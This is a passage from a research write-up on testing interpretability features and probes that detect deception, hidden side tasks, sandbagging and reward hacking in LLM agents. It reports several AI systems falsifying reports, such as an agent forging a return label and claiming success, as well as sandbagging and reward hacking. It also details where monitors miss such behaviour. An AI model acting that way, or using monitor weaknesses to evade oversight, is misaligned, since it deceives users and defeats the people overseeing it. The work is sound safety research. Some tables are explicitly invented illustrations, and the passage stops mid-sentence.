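Any sufficiently large edit will change what a model does, so the effect of a feature has to be compared with the effects of other directions. The best example for deception is Luikham's (2026) *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception*, which studies Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Luikham told the model to be honest or deceptive in the "instructed" prompts, and only gave it an incentive to deceive in the "spontaneous" ones. For each setting, Luikham got a direction by subtracting the average activations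 on honest examples from those on deceptive ones, so the directions come from labelled examples and are not SAE features.

Luikham then steered against deception, at strength 1 in layers 19 to 32, in the spontaneous scenarios where the unsteered model had made something up. The instructed direction turned 96.55% of the responses honest and the spontaneous direction 86.2%, which fits 28 and 25 out of 29 scenarios. Six random directions at the same strength turned an average of 35% honest, so about a third of the scenarios could have looked like successes for any direction. Some responses might also have turned honest on a second attempt without steering, since Luikham selected scenarios where the first attempt was deceptive. But the gap between the two deception directions and the random ones is far too large for that to explain. The outcome was a judge's rating of the response, however, not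 an action.

A steering experiment needs more than one random direction as a control. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) reports an experiment that steered OLMo, an open model, towards or away from a category of story content labelled "social". At strength 16, steering along a random direction lowered the social measure by 6.58 percentage points. Relative to that control, steering one way along the social direction raised the measure by 23.70 points and steering the other way lowered it by 17.78. Relative to the unsteered model, the changes were +17.12 and −24.36, so the choice of baseline reverses which effect looks larger. Another random direction might have raised the measure instead. Nineteen random directions would allow the same rank test as the placebo edits in matched pairs.

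Random directions are also a weak control. In a space with $n$ dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$, or 0.011 for the 8,192 dimensions of Llama-3.1-70B, so a random direction overlaps very little with the direction for any particular concept. Directions for other concepts are a stronger control. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), steering GPT-OSS-20b with SAE features related to scheming increased the model's awareness of being evaluated, but features related to sycophancy increased it by a similar amount, so the effect was not specific to scheming. For the van, good controls would include features for rival buyers, ruthless characters and formal prose.

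Experimenters should hold the steering strength constant across inputs. *Contextual Linear Activation Steering of Language Models* (2026) finds that random directions rarely steer at a fixed strength but can when the strength varies with the context. In that case, information that seems to come from the direction may come from the rule that sets the strength.

Even "equal size" has more than one meaning. Two edits can have the same length, or they can change the model's predictions by the same amount. The usual measure of the second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the next-token probabilities before the edit, $p$, and after it, $p'$:

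$$D_{\text{KL}}(p\,\|\,p') = \sum_{v} p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{p'(v)}$$

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, tested how much this choice matters. They copied the values of a fixed group of SAE features from one sentence to another and checked how the model's preferences changed. For example, they copied values from a sentence with a plural subject to one with a singular subject, then checked whether the model preferred "are" to "is". They computed the feature values in two ways and rescaled the second edit to match the first.

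On 304 new inputs for Llama-3.1-8B, the first edit flipped the answer 175 times. A second edit of the same total length produced all but 11 of those flips and one new one. When the second edit instead had the same KL divergence, the two edits gave the same answer on every input. The average difference in effect was 0.181 logits (the scores that a model turns into probabilities) with equal lengths and 0.021 with equal KL. On 24 inputs about "himself" and "herself", though, matching the length separately at each token gave the smallest difference (0.012, compared with 0.047 for KL). These are grammar tasks, and no matching method was best throughout. It is safest to compare a strategy feature with controls of equal length and again with controls of equal KL, because a result that holds under only one is fragile.

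It is worth steering both toward and away from the feature, though the effects may not be equal and opposite. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, the models mentioned being tested so rarely that steering away from the idea could barely lower the rate. If an agent bluffs in a fifth to a half of unsteered episodes, steering has room to raise or lower that rate. Removing the feature shows whether the agent relies on it at its normal strength, which steering in either direction can't show.

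Every condition also needs a check on general ability. Luikham measured how well the steered model predicted ordinary text, and found large losses at strengths above 1. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Qwen3-32B returned empty responses at some combinations of layer and strength, and the researchers left these out of the averages. A test on an agent should count empty or invalid moves as a separate outcome, because if they are dropped, the remaining episodes may be the ones that steering affected least.

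### When only the wording changes

Steering can succeed because the model writes more cue words. The step-level study by Zhang and colleagues is a good example. They averaged the directions of SAE features specific to reflection, meaning steps that re-examine earlier work, into one direction $\hat{w}$. At the last token of each reasoning step, they rescaled the part of the activation along it:

$$h' = h + \alpha\,\hat{w}\,(\hat{w}^\top h)$$

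With this sign convention, $\alpha = -1$ removes that part completely. The number of reflection steps that DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B took on AIME25, a set of 30 competition maths problems, rose steadily with $\alpha$:

| $\alpha$ | −1.5 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection steps | 58.6 | 73.6 | 90.5 | 131.0 | 166.9 |

The same direction also worked on science and logic questions. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, steering along it raised the number of reflection steps from 53.23 to 62.77 or lowered it to 45.42, depending on the sign. The direction clearly gives control over reflection, and the effect is graded, as one would hope. But removing it completely left 81% of the reflection steps, so most of them did not depend on it.

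The researchers edited the output of the model's last layer, after which no attention layer can pass information to later tokens. The edit can therefore directly affect only the next token, which is the first token of the next step, and any later change has to follow from that token. If the model writes "Wait", it goes on to re-examine its work, so a feature that only promoted the word "Wait" could produce the same results.

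A second direction, which the researchers chose for making the model's predictions more confident, fits this explanation. It reduced reflection steps from 90.53 to 33.77 and backtracking steps from 35.50 to 5.93. "Wait" and "Alternatively" became rarer at the start of steps, and numbers became more common. Accuracy fell from 23.33% to 20.00%, a difference of one problem.

Researchers can check in advance which words a direction promotes. Liu and Deng multiply the normalised decoder direction by the matrix that converts the model's final activations into logits, which gives one score per token. Many features promote a narrow group of words, such as "freezer", "ice" and "frozen". They found that in 88% to 100% of pairs, removing such a feature changed the logit of the top word more than removing another feature of matched size that fired at the same position. If the highest-scoring words for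 the van feature are "another", "offer" and "buyer", the seller will probably talk more about rival offers under steering, whether or not its plan has changed.

Studies of evaluation awareness show why the choice of outcome matters. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, a judge scored responses from 0 to 3 on how clearly they showed awareness of a test. Steering raised the average score by about 0.2 for Olmo3-32B and 1.5 for Qwen3-8B. Because the direction came from prompts that mention evaluators, steering may only have made the models mention evaluators more. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) uses a more objective outcome, the rate at which a specially trained model produces a known marker of that awareness. Adding a sentence to the system prompt saying that the scenario was not an evaluation brought this rate close to zero, while steering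 the activations had less effect.

Games give outcomes that are closer to strategy. *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) steered players along a direction for altruism, which increased both the dollars they gave or offered to another player and how altruistic they sounded. Steering against altruism had weaker and less consistent effects, and extreme strengths degraded the output. The dollar amounts are much better evidence than tone, but a player that has just written a generous speech may give more money to stay consistent with it, so steering could still affect the decision by changing what the player writes first.

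The steering test by Ma and colleagues shows what breakdown can look like. They added each of the top three features from one configuration of their study at twice its largest value on reasoning texts.

| Accuracy on | Unsteered | Feature 0 added | Feature 578 added | Feature 1053 added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 26.7% | 10.0% | 26.7% | 20.0% |
| GPQA | 37.9% | 20.2% | 33.3% | 13.6% |

GPQA questions have four options, so guessing would score 25%. Steering along two of the features lowered the model's score below that, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. These scores are weak evidence against the features, because steering this strongly might damage the model whatever the features represent. A positive result would also have been hard to interpret, because Ma and colleagues note that simple changes in wording can raise scores on these benchmarks.

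### Features that an agent doesn't use

Steering can produce a null result even when a feature tracks the strategy accurately. The encoder reads a pattern in the activation, but the SAE's training doesn't require the rest of the model to respond to the decoder's direction. For example, Yap's probes on a single SAE predicted tool-use eagerness and risk calibration almost equally well, with $R^2$ values of 0.792 and 0.795. Adding the tool-use direction increased the agent's tool calls. Adding the risk direction made the agent ask the user fewer questions, but the agent took no other action instead, and in 70% of scenarios it made no tool calls at all.

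Yap's directions also show that steering may change an agent's behavior in a way that doesn't match the direction's label. All five mainly changed whether the agent acted on its own or asked the user. The deference direction made the agent ask less and act more, even though Yap counts asking the user as a sign of deference. A researcher who tested only that direction and looked for any significant change would have called it a success.

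Activations that are poor for detecting a behavior can also be good for steering it. Luikham found that at the last token of the prompt, probes could barely tell which spontaneous responses would be deceptive, with a balanced accuracy of 0.530, compared with 0.934 on the response tokens. Yet the best steering directions came from the last prompt token, possibly because the outcome is still open there, so there is little to detect but a small change can affect everything that follows. Turn-averaged features are read from the response, where detection works best but steering may not.

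Probes trained on spontaneous deception transferred better to instructed deception than the reverse, but directions from instructed deception were more effective for steering. On spontaneous prompts, the instructed direction raised the average fabrication score from 6.2 to 84.8 out of 100, while the spontaneous direction raised it only to 45.9.

Interpretability scores are a poor guide to how well features steer a model. Wang, Hu and colleagues trained 90 SAEs on three models and compared each SAE's label quality with its steering score. The rank correlation was 0.298, so the SAE with better labels also steered better in about 65% of pairs, compared with 50% by chance. When they kept only the features with the largest effect on the model's next-token confidence, steering improved but the correlation fell to about zero.

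Steering one feature can also fail because the strategy is spread over many features. If 20 perpendicular features contribute equally to the vector representing the strategy, removing one leaves 95% of the vector's squared length, and the agent may not change noticeably. Removing the whole group would then have an effect, but it would support a claim about the group rather than the labeled feature. As a positive control, researchers can steer with the average difference between activations on bluffs and on honest turns. If the control works and the feature doesn't, the layer and tokens were suitable and the feature is not enough on its own. If neither works, the experiment can't show much about the feature.

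### A van negotiation scored by its moves

To test whether the van feature affects bluffing and not just talk about rival offers, an experiment should measure a move that the environment records. Suppose the seller may accept any price of at least $12,000 and the scripted buyer offers $13,000. After some chat, the seller chooses one of two codes. One declares that the seller has another offer, which makes the buyer raise its price by $500, and the other declares that it has none. The codes are random letters that change in every episode, so a direction that only makes the word "offer" more likely doesn't favour either code. The buyer then makes its final offer, and the seller accepts it or lets the buyer leave.

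The inbox contains a real offer of $14,000 in half the episodes and is empty in the other half. With an empty inbox, a bluffing seller should declare an offer but still accept the buyer's final price, because it knows it has no alternative. A seller that has come to believe the other offer exists should be more willing to refuse that price.

| What the added direction changes | Talk of rival offers | False declarations | Final price accepted, empty inbox |
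|---|---|---|---|
| Willingness to bluff | More | More | As before |
| Wording | More | As before | As before |
| Belief that an offer exists | More | More | Less often |
| Ability to play the game | Unpredictable | Towards 50% | Towards 50% |

The last row describes an agent that has broken down and picks codes at random. If the unsteered seller makes false declarations in 20% of episodes, this agent would seem to bluff more. The breakdown can be detected in episodes with a real offer, because the agent would also stop declaring that offer.

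The experimenters choose the steering strength using 50 separate negotiation scenarios. They take the highest strength at which the seller still makes valid moves and answers routine questions about mileage and service history as well as it does without steering. They select on ability because picking the strength that produced the most bluffing would inflate the measured effect. They then steer both the context and the seller's own turns in 200 new scenarios of each kind. The results below are invented.

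| Condition | False declarations, empty inbox | Declarations of a real offer | Final price accepted, empty inbox |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 20% | 96% | 97% |
| Feature added | 48% | 95% | 96% |
| Feature removed | 8% | 95% | 97% |
| "Rival buyers" feature added | 24% | 96% | 96% |
| 19 random directions | 15% to 27% | 90% to 97% | 93% to 98% |

Adding the feature raises false declarations by 28 points, with a standard error of about 4.5, far more than any random direction does. Breakdown into random choice can't explain the increase, because the seller would have to choose at random in 93% of episodes to reach 48%, and its declarations of real offers would fall to about 53%. The seller also still accepts the final price, so it probably hasn't started to believe the offer is real. Removing the feature reduces false declarations, which suggests that the seller uses this direction even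 without steering.

The chat could still cause part of the effect if the seller first writes about a rival buyer and then declares an offer to match. To measure this, the experimenters can copy the steered seller's messages into unsteered episodes, stopping just before the seller chooses a code. If false declarations rise from 20% to 30%, the messages alone account for about 10 points of the 28-point increase, though this estimate is rough because the copied messages are off-policy. If the rate rises to 48%, the messages are enough to explain the whole increase, and the experiment provides no evidence that the feature affects bluffing in any other way.

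## Testing on held-out agent episodes with known ground truth

The van game gives clear results because its designers built every part around one feature. But an overseer would use the feature elsewhere, on agents that write code, sort email or pay bills. To test whether it works there, researchers freeze the feature, score it on complete episodes from environments not used to choose it, and compare the scores with what each agent did. Most published results come from trained probes. The few tests of SAE features are smaller, and their results are mixed.

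### What a label establishes

The comparison needs a label for each episode or step, and the usual sources of labels establish different things.

| Source of the label | What it establishes | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Assigned role in a game | The agent has a reason to deceive | Whether a particular statement is a lie |
| Instructed side task | The agent has an order to do something the user didn't ask for, and the log shows what it did | Whether an agent that deceives without an order looks the same inside |
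| Model organism | Training rewarded a known goal or behaviour | Whether that goal is active in this episode |
| Record of what the agent observed and then reported | The report contradicts or omits something the agent had seen | Whether the agent meant to mislead or made a mistake |

The rules of a game can give an agent a motive to deceive. In Among Us, most players are Crewmates with simple tasks to finish, and a few are Impostors who try to eliminate the others without getting caught. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a text version in which agents act privately in one phase and discuss whom to eject in the next. For their paper *Among Us*, Golechha and Garriga-Alonso (2025) built their version so that deception would emerge in pursuit of a longer-term goal rather than in answer to a single question. But role is an unreliable label for deception,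 because an Impostor may tell the truth about where it has been and a Crewmate may accuse the wrong player in good faith. The agent's role is also in its context, so a feature could separate the roles very well just by responding to the word "Impostor". Hollinsworth and colleagues used the same game to generate some of their training data, but labelled each transcript by whether it contained a knowing falsehood.

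The hidden-goal organisms used for matched denials get their labels from training, and a detector can respond to the organism without responding to the behaviour. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), auditors applied deception probes to models that underperform on purpose. One model, Cedar, scored high across many evaluations, but in tic-tac-toe its deception scores tended to be higher when it played correctly than when it blundered deliberately. Another model, Oak, scored no higher while sandbagging than after it received its password. Success on Cedar alone would have been a poor guide to how well the probes work in general.

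### Transfer between instructed and spontaneous deception

Instructing a model to deceive is an easy way to get labelled examples. Besides steering, Luikham tested how well probes transfer between these examples and spontaneous deception, where the model had an incentive to deceive but no instruction to do so. The test used single responses, not agent episodes.

| Probe trained on | Tested on | Balanced accuracy |
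|---|---|---|
| Instructed deception | Instructed deception | 1.000 |
| Spontaneous deception | Instructed deception | 0.980 |
| Spontaneous deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.934 |
| Instructed deception | Spontaneous deception | 0.893 |

A probe trained on instructed deception looks perfect when tested on more of the same, but its score drops by about 11 points, to 0.893, on spontaneous deception, the kind an overseer cares about. Even 0.893 is a best case, because it comes from the combination of token positions that transferred best. Probes that also had to name the type of deception transferred much worse. Those trained on instructed examples correctly classified 16.4% of spontaneous fabrications and 39.3% of spontaneous omissions, compared with 99.5% of honest responses. Those trained on spontaneous examples correctly classified 100% of instructed fabrications and 92% of instructed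 omissions.

Luikham suggests that spontaneous deception leaves subtler traces, so a probe that learns to find them also finds the obvious ones. Alternatively, a probe could score perfectly on the instructed prompts by recognising the order they contain to be honest or deceptive. This can't be the whole explanation, because the spontaneous prompts contain no such order and the probe still reached 0.893 on them. The directions for instructed and spontaneous deception also overlap far more than unrelated directions would, with a cosine of 0.519 for fabrication and 0.435 for omission.

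Label errors may explain some of the shortfall in accuracy on spontaneous deception. A judge model labelled the spontaneous responses, and in a check of 120 steered and unsteered responses, its ratings agreed with a person's in 85% of cases for fabrication and 82% for omission. Still, a feature that does well only on instructed episodes hasn't yet been shown to detect deception in ordinary use.

### Holding out whole environments

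A random split into training and test data can leave the same surface cue in both parts. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) give a clear example in *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*. They looked for SAE features that separate failed from successful runs of GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model, on a single-step task. The model reads a sentence in which one person gives another an object, and has to supply the recipient's name. It failed on 61 of 300 prompts.

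Of the 24,576 features, the one that separated the failures best had a Cohen's $d$ of 2.93 and a label about cryptographic keys. The object in 45 of the prompts was "the keys". GPT-2 failed on 42 of those prompts and on only 19 of the other 255, and the feature was almost silent unless keys were mentioned. A detector that simply looks for the word "keys" would catch 42 of the 61 failures and wrongly flag 3 of the 239 successes, which gives

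$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{42}{61} - \frac{3}{239}\right) = 0.838$$

The feature's AUROC was 0.839, so one word accounts for essentially all of it.

In further controls, Moghadasi and Ghaderi found that removing the feature didn't help the model, which got 2 of the 45 "keys" prompts right instead of 3. A classifier on the raw activations predicted failure as well as one on the 100 best SAE features (0.929 and 0.927). When they drew new prompts with other random seeds, GPT-2 kept failing on "keys", but the feature ranked first in only one of five draws. Without the "keys" prompts, the number of statistically significant features fell from 146 to 5, partly because fewer failures remained.

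They had used five-fold cross-validation, which repeatedly trains a classifier on four fifths of the prompts and tests it on the rest. This can't expose the problem, because every fold contains prompts about keys. Holding out all the prompts about keys would expose it. For agents, the equivalent is to hold out whole environments whose tasks, tools and formats differ from those used to select the feature. A feature selected on van sales and tested on other van sales may pass only because it detects talk of prices.

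Researchers should hold out strategies as well. If they found the van feature on invented offers, the test should include sellers who hide a fault, and perhaps a coding agent that conceals broken tests. If the feature detects only invented offers, it may still be useful, but its label should be narrower. Researchers should report scores separately for each environment and strategy, because an average can hide a complete failure on one of them.

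The SAE dictionary is one of the choices to freeze, along with the layer, pooling rule and threshold. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) looks for features of success and failure in models that control robots, and it trains its SAE on all 500 recorded runs. SAE training uses no outcome labels, so the SAE can't learn them directly, but its features may still fit peculiarities of those runs. Keeping the test runs out of SAE training is a simple precaution.

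### When the strategy begins

Even a thoroughly deceptive episode is largely ordinary work, so a single label for the whole episode is too coarse for testing a turn-level feature. Hollinsworth and colleagues labelled individual steps, each consisting of some reasoning, a tool call and its result. Their agents worked in SHADE-Arena, which has everyday and office tasks such as paying friends back after a trip, and BashArena, which has programming and system administration tasks. In honest episodes the agent got only the user's task, while in the others its instructions also included a side task the user had not asked for.

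Claude Haiku 5.5 read each step in isolation and decided whether it served the side task. The onset is the first step it judged to serve the side task. That step and all later ones are positives, while earlier steps and all steps of honest episodes are negatives. For the largest Qwen agent on SHADE-Arena, this gave 4,807 positives, 5,875 negatives from before the onset, and 11,021 negatives from honest episodes.

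The steps before the onset are valuable because the agent already has the extra instruction. Suppose a detector only recognises that instruction and gives the same high score to every step of a side-task episode. It would separate the positives perfectly from honest steps, but not at all from the steps before the onset, so its overall AUROC would be

$$\frac{11{,}021 \times 1 + 5{,}875 \times 0.5}{16{,}896} = 0.826$$

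The same detector would have an AUROC of 1 if the negatives came only from honest episodes. The best probe on this agent had an overall AUROC of 0.987. Even if it perfectly separated the steps from honest episodes, it would need an AUROC of at least 0.96 against the steps before the onset to reach that figure. It must therefore have detected a change within the episode.

Steps before the onset also have a shorter context than steps after it. Honest episodes include late steps, but not the instruction, so a feature that responds to the instruction more strongly as the episode goes on could pass both comparisons. Comparing steps with the same number across runs of the same scenario would rule this out. If the agent turns to the side task at step 10 in one run and step 30 in another, step 20 is a positive example in the first and a negative example in the second. The instruction and step number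 are the same in both.

Whether these steps should count as negatives depends on what the feature is claimed to track. They are negatives for a feature labelled "is acting against the user's request", because the agent has not yet done so. But a feature labelled "intends to pursue a hidden task" might rightly be high from the moment the agent accepts the instruction. Labels for later steps also depend on the claim. Hollinsworth and colleagues score an added question about whether the agent has done anything the user didn't ask for. Once it has, the answer "No" stays false even when the agent returns to the user's task. A feature that tracks only the current turn should be low on such a step, so testing it requires a separate label for each turn.

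The onset labels are good but imperfect. On SHADE-Arena, the judge kept an estimated 97.3% of its labels when the researchers also showed it the agent's private reasoning. But a stronger model with the full transcript agreed with the original label on only 9 of 40 disputed steps from a representative sample. The researchers also left out side-task episodes in which the judge marked no step. In one scenario, Kimi K3 completed the side task in 24 of 25 episodes, but the judge found an onset in only 4. Exclusions like these probably remove some of the hardest cases and so make every detector look better.

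### Results on the side-task episodes

Hollinsworth and colleagues trained probes on their dataset of false statements and applied them unchanged to the agent episodes, so both environments were new to the probes. For comparison, language models read the user's task and the transcript and gave each step a suspicion score. These text monitors had no access to the agent's reasoning or its instructions.

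| | SHADE-Arena | BashArena |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes per agent | 700 | 3,140 |
| AUROC of the best probe | 98.7% | 98.0% |
| AUROC of the best text monitor | 97.7% | 97.6% |

The differences in AUROC are small because most pairs of steps are easy to rank. A deployed monitor must work at a low false-positive rate, where the share of positives it catches depends on the few honest steps with the highest scores. On the same BashArena steps, at a 1% false-positive rate, the probe caught 73% of the positives and the best text monitor caught 35%, although their AUROCs differ by less than half a point.

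The researchers set each threshold on the test episodes so that 1% of the negative steps were flagged. The false positive rate is therefore 1% by construction and might be higher in a new environment. All the detectors had this advantage, so it distorts the comparison between them less than it distorts their recall figures. The researchers also compared three follow-up questions on the BashArena episodes and chose a more specific one, which raised the AUROC by 0.03 to 0.07 on two agents and by up to 0.12 on the third.

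Increasing the training data from 39,000 rows to the full 152,980 raised the AUROC on SHADE-Arena for all 12 combinations of probe and agent, and the 95% interval for the gain excluded zero for 9 of them. Most gains were at most 0.01, but one probe gained 0.175 on Kimi K3. Drawing 39,000 rows from 28 families of data instead of 14 had little effect, changing the average AUROC by at most 0.005. Model size had a large effect. The same probe design caught 73% of the positives on the largest Qwen agent in SHADE-Arena and 14% on the smallest.

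No pooling method was best for every agent. One probe uses the mean and covariance of the activations in the final exchange, while a simpler one reads a single token. On SHADE-Arena, at a 1% false-positive rate, the mean-and-covariance probe caught 64.5% of the positives on Kimi K3, and the single-token probe caught 16.4%. On Nemotron-3 Ultra, the single-token probe did better, catching 45.6% compared with 29.1%.

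These results are strong for detecting side-task work but are weaker evidence about strategy. After the onset, the transcript contains the actions themselves, and a text monitor can reach 97.6% from those. The agent's wording sometimes makes detection even easier. The largest Qwen agent used a phrase such as "side task" in its visible text or tool calls in 125 to 423 of the 628 BashArena episodes for each side task. Kimi K3 did so in only 8 to 24, yet the probe caught 92% of its positives, compared with 76% for the best monitor, so the probe doesn't depend on the agent naming what it is doing.

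Keywords would be a poor substitute for ground-truth labels in BashArena because honest agents often do things that look suspicious. In most honest episodes, the agent read or edited the firewall's list of allowed addresses, as many of the users' tasks require. A feature for "changes security settings" would often fire in those episodes.

### Reports checked against the record

*AgentDecept* (Zhang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent under pressure during everyday tasks in simulated email, shopping, payment and music apps, without telling it to deceive. It then checks the agent's report against what the agent had seen. The benchmark has 477 versions of 257 tasks, each with a counterpart without pressure. The pressure may be an order from someone in authority, a threat to the agent's future, a sponsor's preference, a corrupted file or tool, a user's mistaken belief, or a limit on queries.

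In one task, the agent had to return a cabinet and forward the return label to a friend, but the attachment was unreadable. One agent told the user this. Another wrote its own label file, sent that, and reported that it had forwarded the printable label. The second agent scored higher on task completion, so task success can't be used as a label for honesty.

A judge model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, votes three times on each episode. It may use only evidence available when the agent made its report, so the result of a call in one turn counts as known from the next turn onward. It sorts misleading reports into three types:

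- Falsification: an explicit claim that the record contradicts.
- Concealment: leaving out a known and important fact from a report that should include it.
- Equivocation: evasive or downplaying wording about a known problem.

The share of episodes judged deceptive ranged from none of 472 for Claude Opus 5 to 24.8% of 459 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Most of these deceptive episodes were falsifications. An episode could be labeled deceptive if its report was misleading, whether or not the model intended to mislead. In one run, GLM 5.3 FlashX wrote invented tool outputs and return numbers into its own response and then reported success, although the real calls had failed. The model may have been lying or may have mistaken its inventions for real results.

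The experiment also shows why the presence of pressure can't serve as the label. Zhang and colleagues took 24 tasks in which Gemini 3.8 Flash had deceived after an order from an authority, and delayed the order. When they delayed it until turn 15, the agent received it in only 9 of 24 runs. Six runs were judged deceptive, and in four of those the agent had never received the order.

The researchers then replayed Gemini's transcripts through an open model, GLM-4.7-Flash, and trained probes on its activations. They scored each episode by the highest probe score on any of the agent's tokens.

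| Target | Deceptive / other episodes | AUROC | Recall at 1% | Recall at 2% | Recall at 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Falsification | 37 / 295 | 0.979 | 18.9% | 56.8% | 100% |
| Any of the three types | 39 / 293 | 0.943 | 17.9% | 35.9% | 74.4% |

The false-alarm rates in this table are per turn, but recall is per episode. Episodes in the benchmark average 16 turns, so a false-alarm rate of 2% per turn would flag about 28% of honest episodes if false alarms were independent. All but two of the 39 deceptive episodes involved falsification, so the experiment barely tests detection of concealment.

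GLM is only a reader model here, and the labels also came from a model that read the transcripts, so at best the probes can reproduce that model's labels with less compute. They are still a useful baseline for features from the acting agent's activations.

### SAE features on lies and reward hacking

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAE features with deception-related labels activate when a model lies. They adapted a party game of secret roles so that each model led the hidden faction and the other players demanded to know its side. Telling the truth would probably lose the game. All 38 models lied at least once. When Gemma lied, features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" and "deception and manipulation" were mostly inactive. Only one, labeled for secrecy in interactions, activated reliably.

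DeLeeuw and colleagues also turned more than 100 deception-related features up or down in Llama 3.3 70B, and the model kept lying. Turning down a feature for bananas stopped it from mentioning bananas, so the method could change at least some outputs. The samples were small, with 2 to 30 trials per model in the main game. Because the team searched for features by label, the result is stronger evidence that labels can be unreliable than that no feature tracks lying. Golechha and Garriga-Alonso found two SAE features that detected deception well in Among Us, though they could not use them to steer the model.

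A second experiment by DeLeeuw and colleagues started from behaviour and looked for related features. They gave Llama 149 prompts about insider trading and ranked features by how much they differed between responses that made the trade and responses that refused. Plots of the activations separated the two groups. But the top features had labels about quantity fields, securities regulation, financial transactions and code for executing trades. A response that places an order naturally contains more of this content, and the researchers selected and plotted the features using the same prompts. The separation is therefore not evidence of a feature for deception.

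Reward hacking means exploiting flaws in how a task is scored instead of doing what its designer wanted. Some cases leave an exact trace, like the duplicate messages that Yan and colleagues could count in the Diplomacy logs. In *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026) tried to detect it more generally. They fine-tuned three models on ordinary instructions and, separately, on examples of reward hacking. They then trained SAEs on the activations of both versions, and trained a classifier on compressed SAE features to tell the versions apart. They averaged the classifier's output over tokens and layers to get one score per response.

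For the test, they used versions trained on mixtures with 5% to 90% reward-hacking examples, which the classifier had never seen. The scores rose with the share of such examples. Compared with GPT-4o's judgements of the responses, the monitor's F1, which combines precision and recall, was between 0.760 and 0.946 on these mixtures. That sounds good, but F1 depends on how common the behaviour is. If a share $p$ of a model's responses are reward hacks, a monitor that flags every response has

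$$F_1 = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

which is 0.89 when $p$ is 0.8. An AUROC within each model would show whether the monitor can tell its responses apart.

A second problem is that the training labels record which version of the model wrote a response, not whether the response was a reward hack. The two versions were trained on different datasets, so the classifier could have learned the style of either dataset, and the mixtures contain the same styles. A better control would be a model trained on honest answers to the reward-hacking prompts.

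Pooling the score by averaging over the whole span of written reasoning would dilute the signal in both models, because Llama's score was high at the start and then declined, while Qwen's rose towards the end. A threshold chosen for early steps on one model could also miss the signal in the other.

### False alarms when bad episodes are rare

Test sets usually contain about as many bad episodes as honest ones, or more, whereas in ordinary use bad episodes may be very rare. Suppose one episode in 1,000 is bad, and a feature catches 90% of the bad episodes and wrongly flags 1% of the honest ones. Among 100,000 episodes it raises 90 correct alarms and 999 false ones, so the share of alarms that are right is

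$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.001}{0.9 \times 0.001 + 0.01 \times 0.999} = 8.3\%$$

Such a feature would be far too unreliable to use for shutting agents down automatically. It could still be very useful for choosing which episodes people review, because they would find 90 of the 100 bad episodes by reading 1,089 instead of 100,000.

The numbers are much worse if the 1% applies to each step. An honest episode with 50 independent steps would trigger at least one false alarm with probability

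$$1 - 0.99^{50} = 0.395$$

With about 39% of honest episodes flagged, only about one alarm in 400 would be correct, even if the feature caught every bad episode. To flag only 1% of honest episodes, the false-alarm rate per step would have to be about 0.02%.

Real steps aren't independent. A feature that misfires on one tool's output will probably misfire every time the agent calls that tool, which concentrates the false alarms in fewer episodes. The honest BashArena episodes of the largest Qwen agent average 78 steps. A feature with a 1% false-alarm rate per step would flag 54% of episodes that long if its false alarms were independent, and perhaps only a few percent if they were tightly clustered. Researchers therefore have to measure the per-episode rate directly, on complete honest episodes.

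Measuring a low false-alarm rate takes many honest episodes. For half the alarms to be right in the example above, the feature could flag no more than 0.09% of honest episodes. If it flags none of $n$ independent honest episodes, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about $3/n$. The 350 honest SHADE-Arena episodes for one agent could at best show that the rate is below about 0.9%. Showing that it is below 0.09% would take more than 3,300 honest episodes with no false alarms, preferably from many different environments.

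## Combining the test results for one feature

Most features pass some tests and fail others. As an example with invented results, suppose researchers have run the full sequence of tests on three turn-level features of the van seller. A labelling model named them "invents a rival offer", "conceals a fault in the van" and "lies about its lowest price". Each label describes a different lie, so each feature has its own test episodes and text baseline.

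| Test | False offer | Hidden fault | False limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of the feature / best text baseline | 0.93 / 0.71 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.94 / 0.73 |
| Fires on cue-free lies | 64% | 9% | 66% |
| Fires on cue-only honest turns | 8% | 71% | 7% |
| Matched pairs in which the lie scores higher | 91 of 100 | 52 of 100 | 93 of 100 |
| False declarations, unsteered / feature added | 20% / 48% | 22% / 23% | 31% / 30% |
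| Held-out lies caught at 1% false alarms | 58% | 6% | 61% |

### The strongest claim for each feature

The false-offer feature passes everything, and a paper could describe it like this:

When the seller mentions a rival offer, this feature is higher if the seller's records show no such offer, even when the message is the same. Adding the feature raised the rate of false declarations from 20% to 48%. With a false alarm rate of 1%, the feature detected 58% of invented offers in new environments.

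The results don't justify calling this feature "the model's deception feature", because nobody tested it on other lies and other directions might work as well. The next step is to sort the lies it missed (42%) by environment and type, which needs no new data. The best experiment after that is to score a few hundred honest turns in which the seller quotes or translates someone else's false offer, because matched pairs don't separate an attempt to mislead from a mismatch with the records.

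The hidden-fault feature looks nearly as good in the first row, but so does its text baseline. With 100 lies and 100 honest turns, an AUROC of 0.92 has a standard error of about 0.02, which is the whole gap between them. The cue tests then settle the matter. When researchers add the feature, the seller writes "well maintained" twice as often but fills in the coded condition form as before. The strongest claim is about wording:

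> This feature fires on reassuring language about the van's condition, which sellers in these episodes often used when they concealed a fault.

This feature is not worth testing further. It would be better to use the same data to train a probe on half of the matched pairs and test it on the other half, which takes a few hours. If the probe works, the layer contains information about concealment that this feature misses. If it fails, the next search should start at another layer.

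The false-limit feature reads the lie well, but neither adding nor removing it changes anything the seller does:

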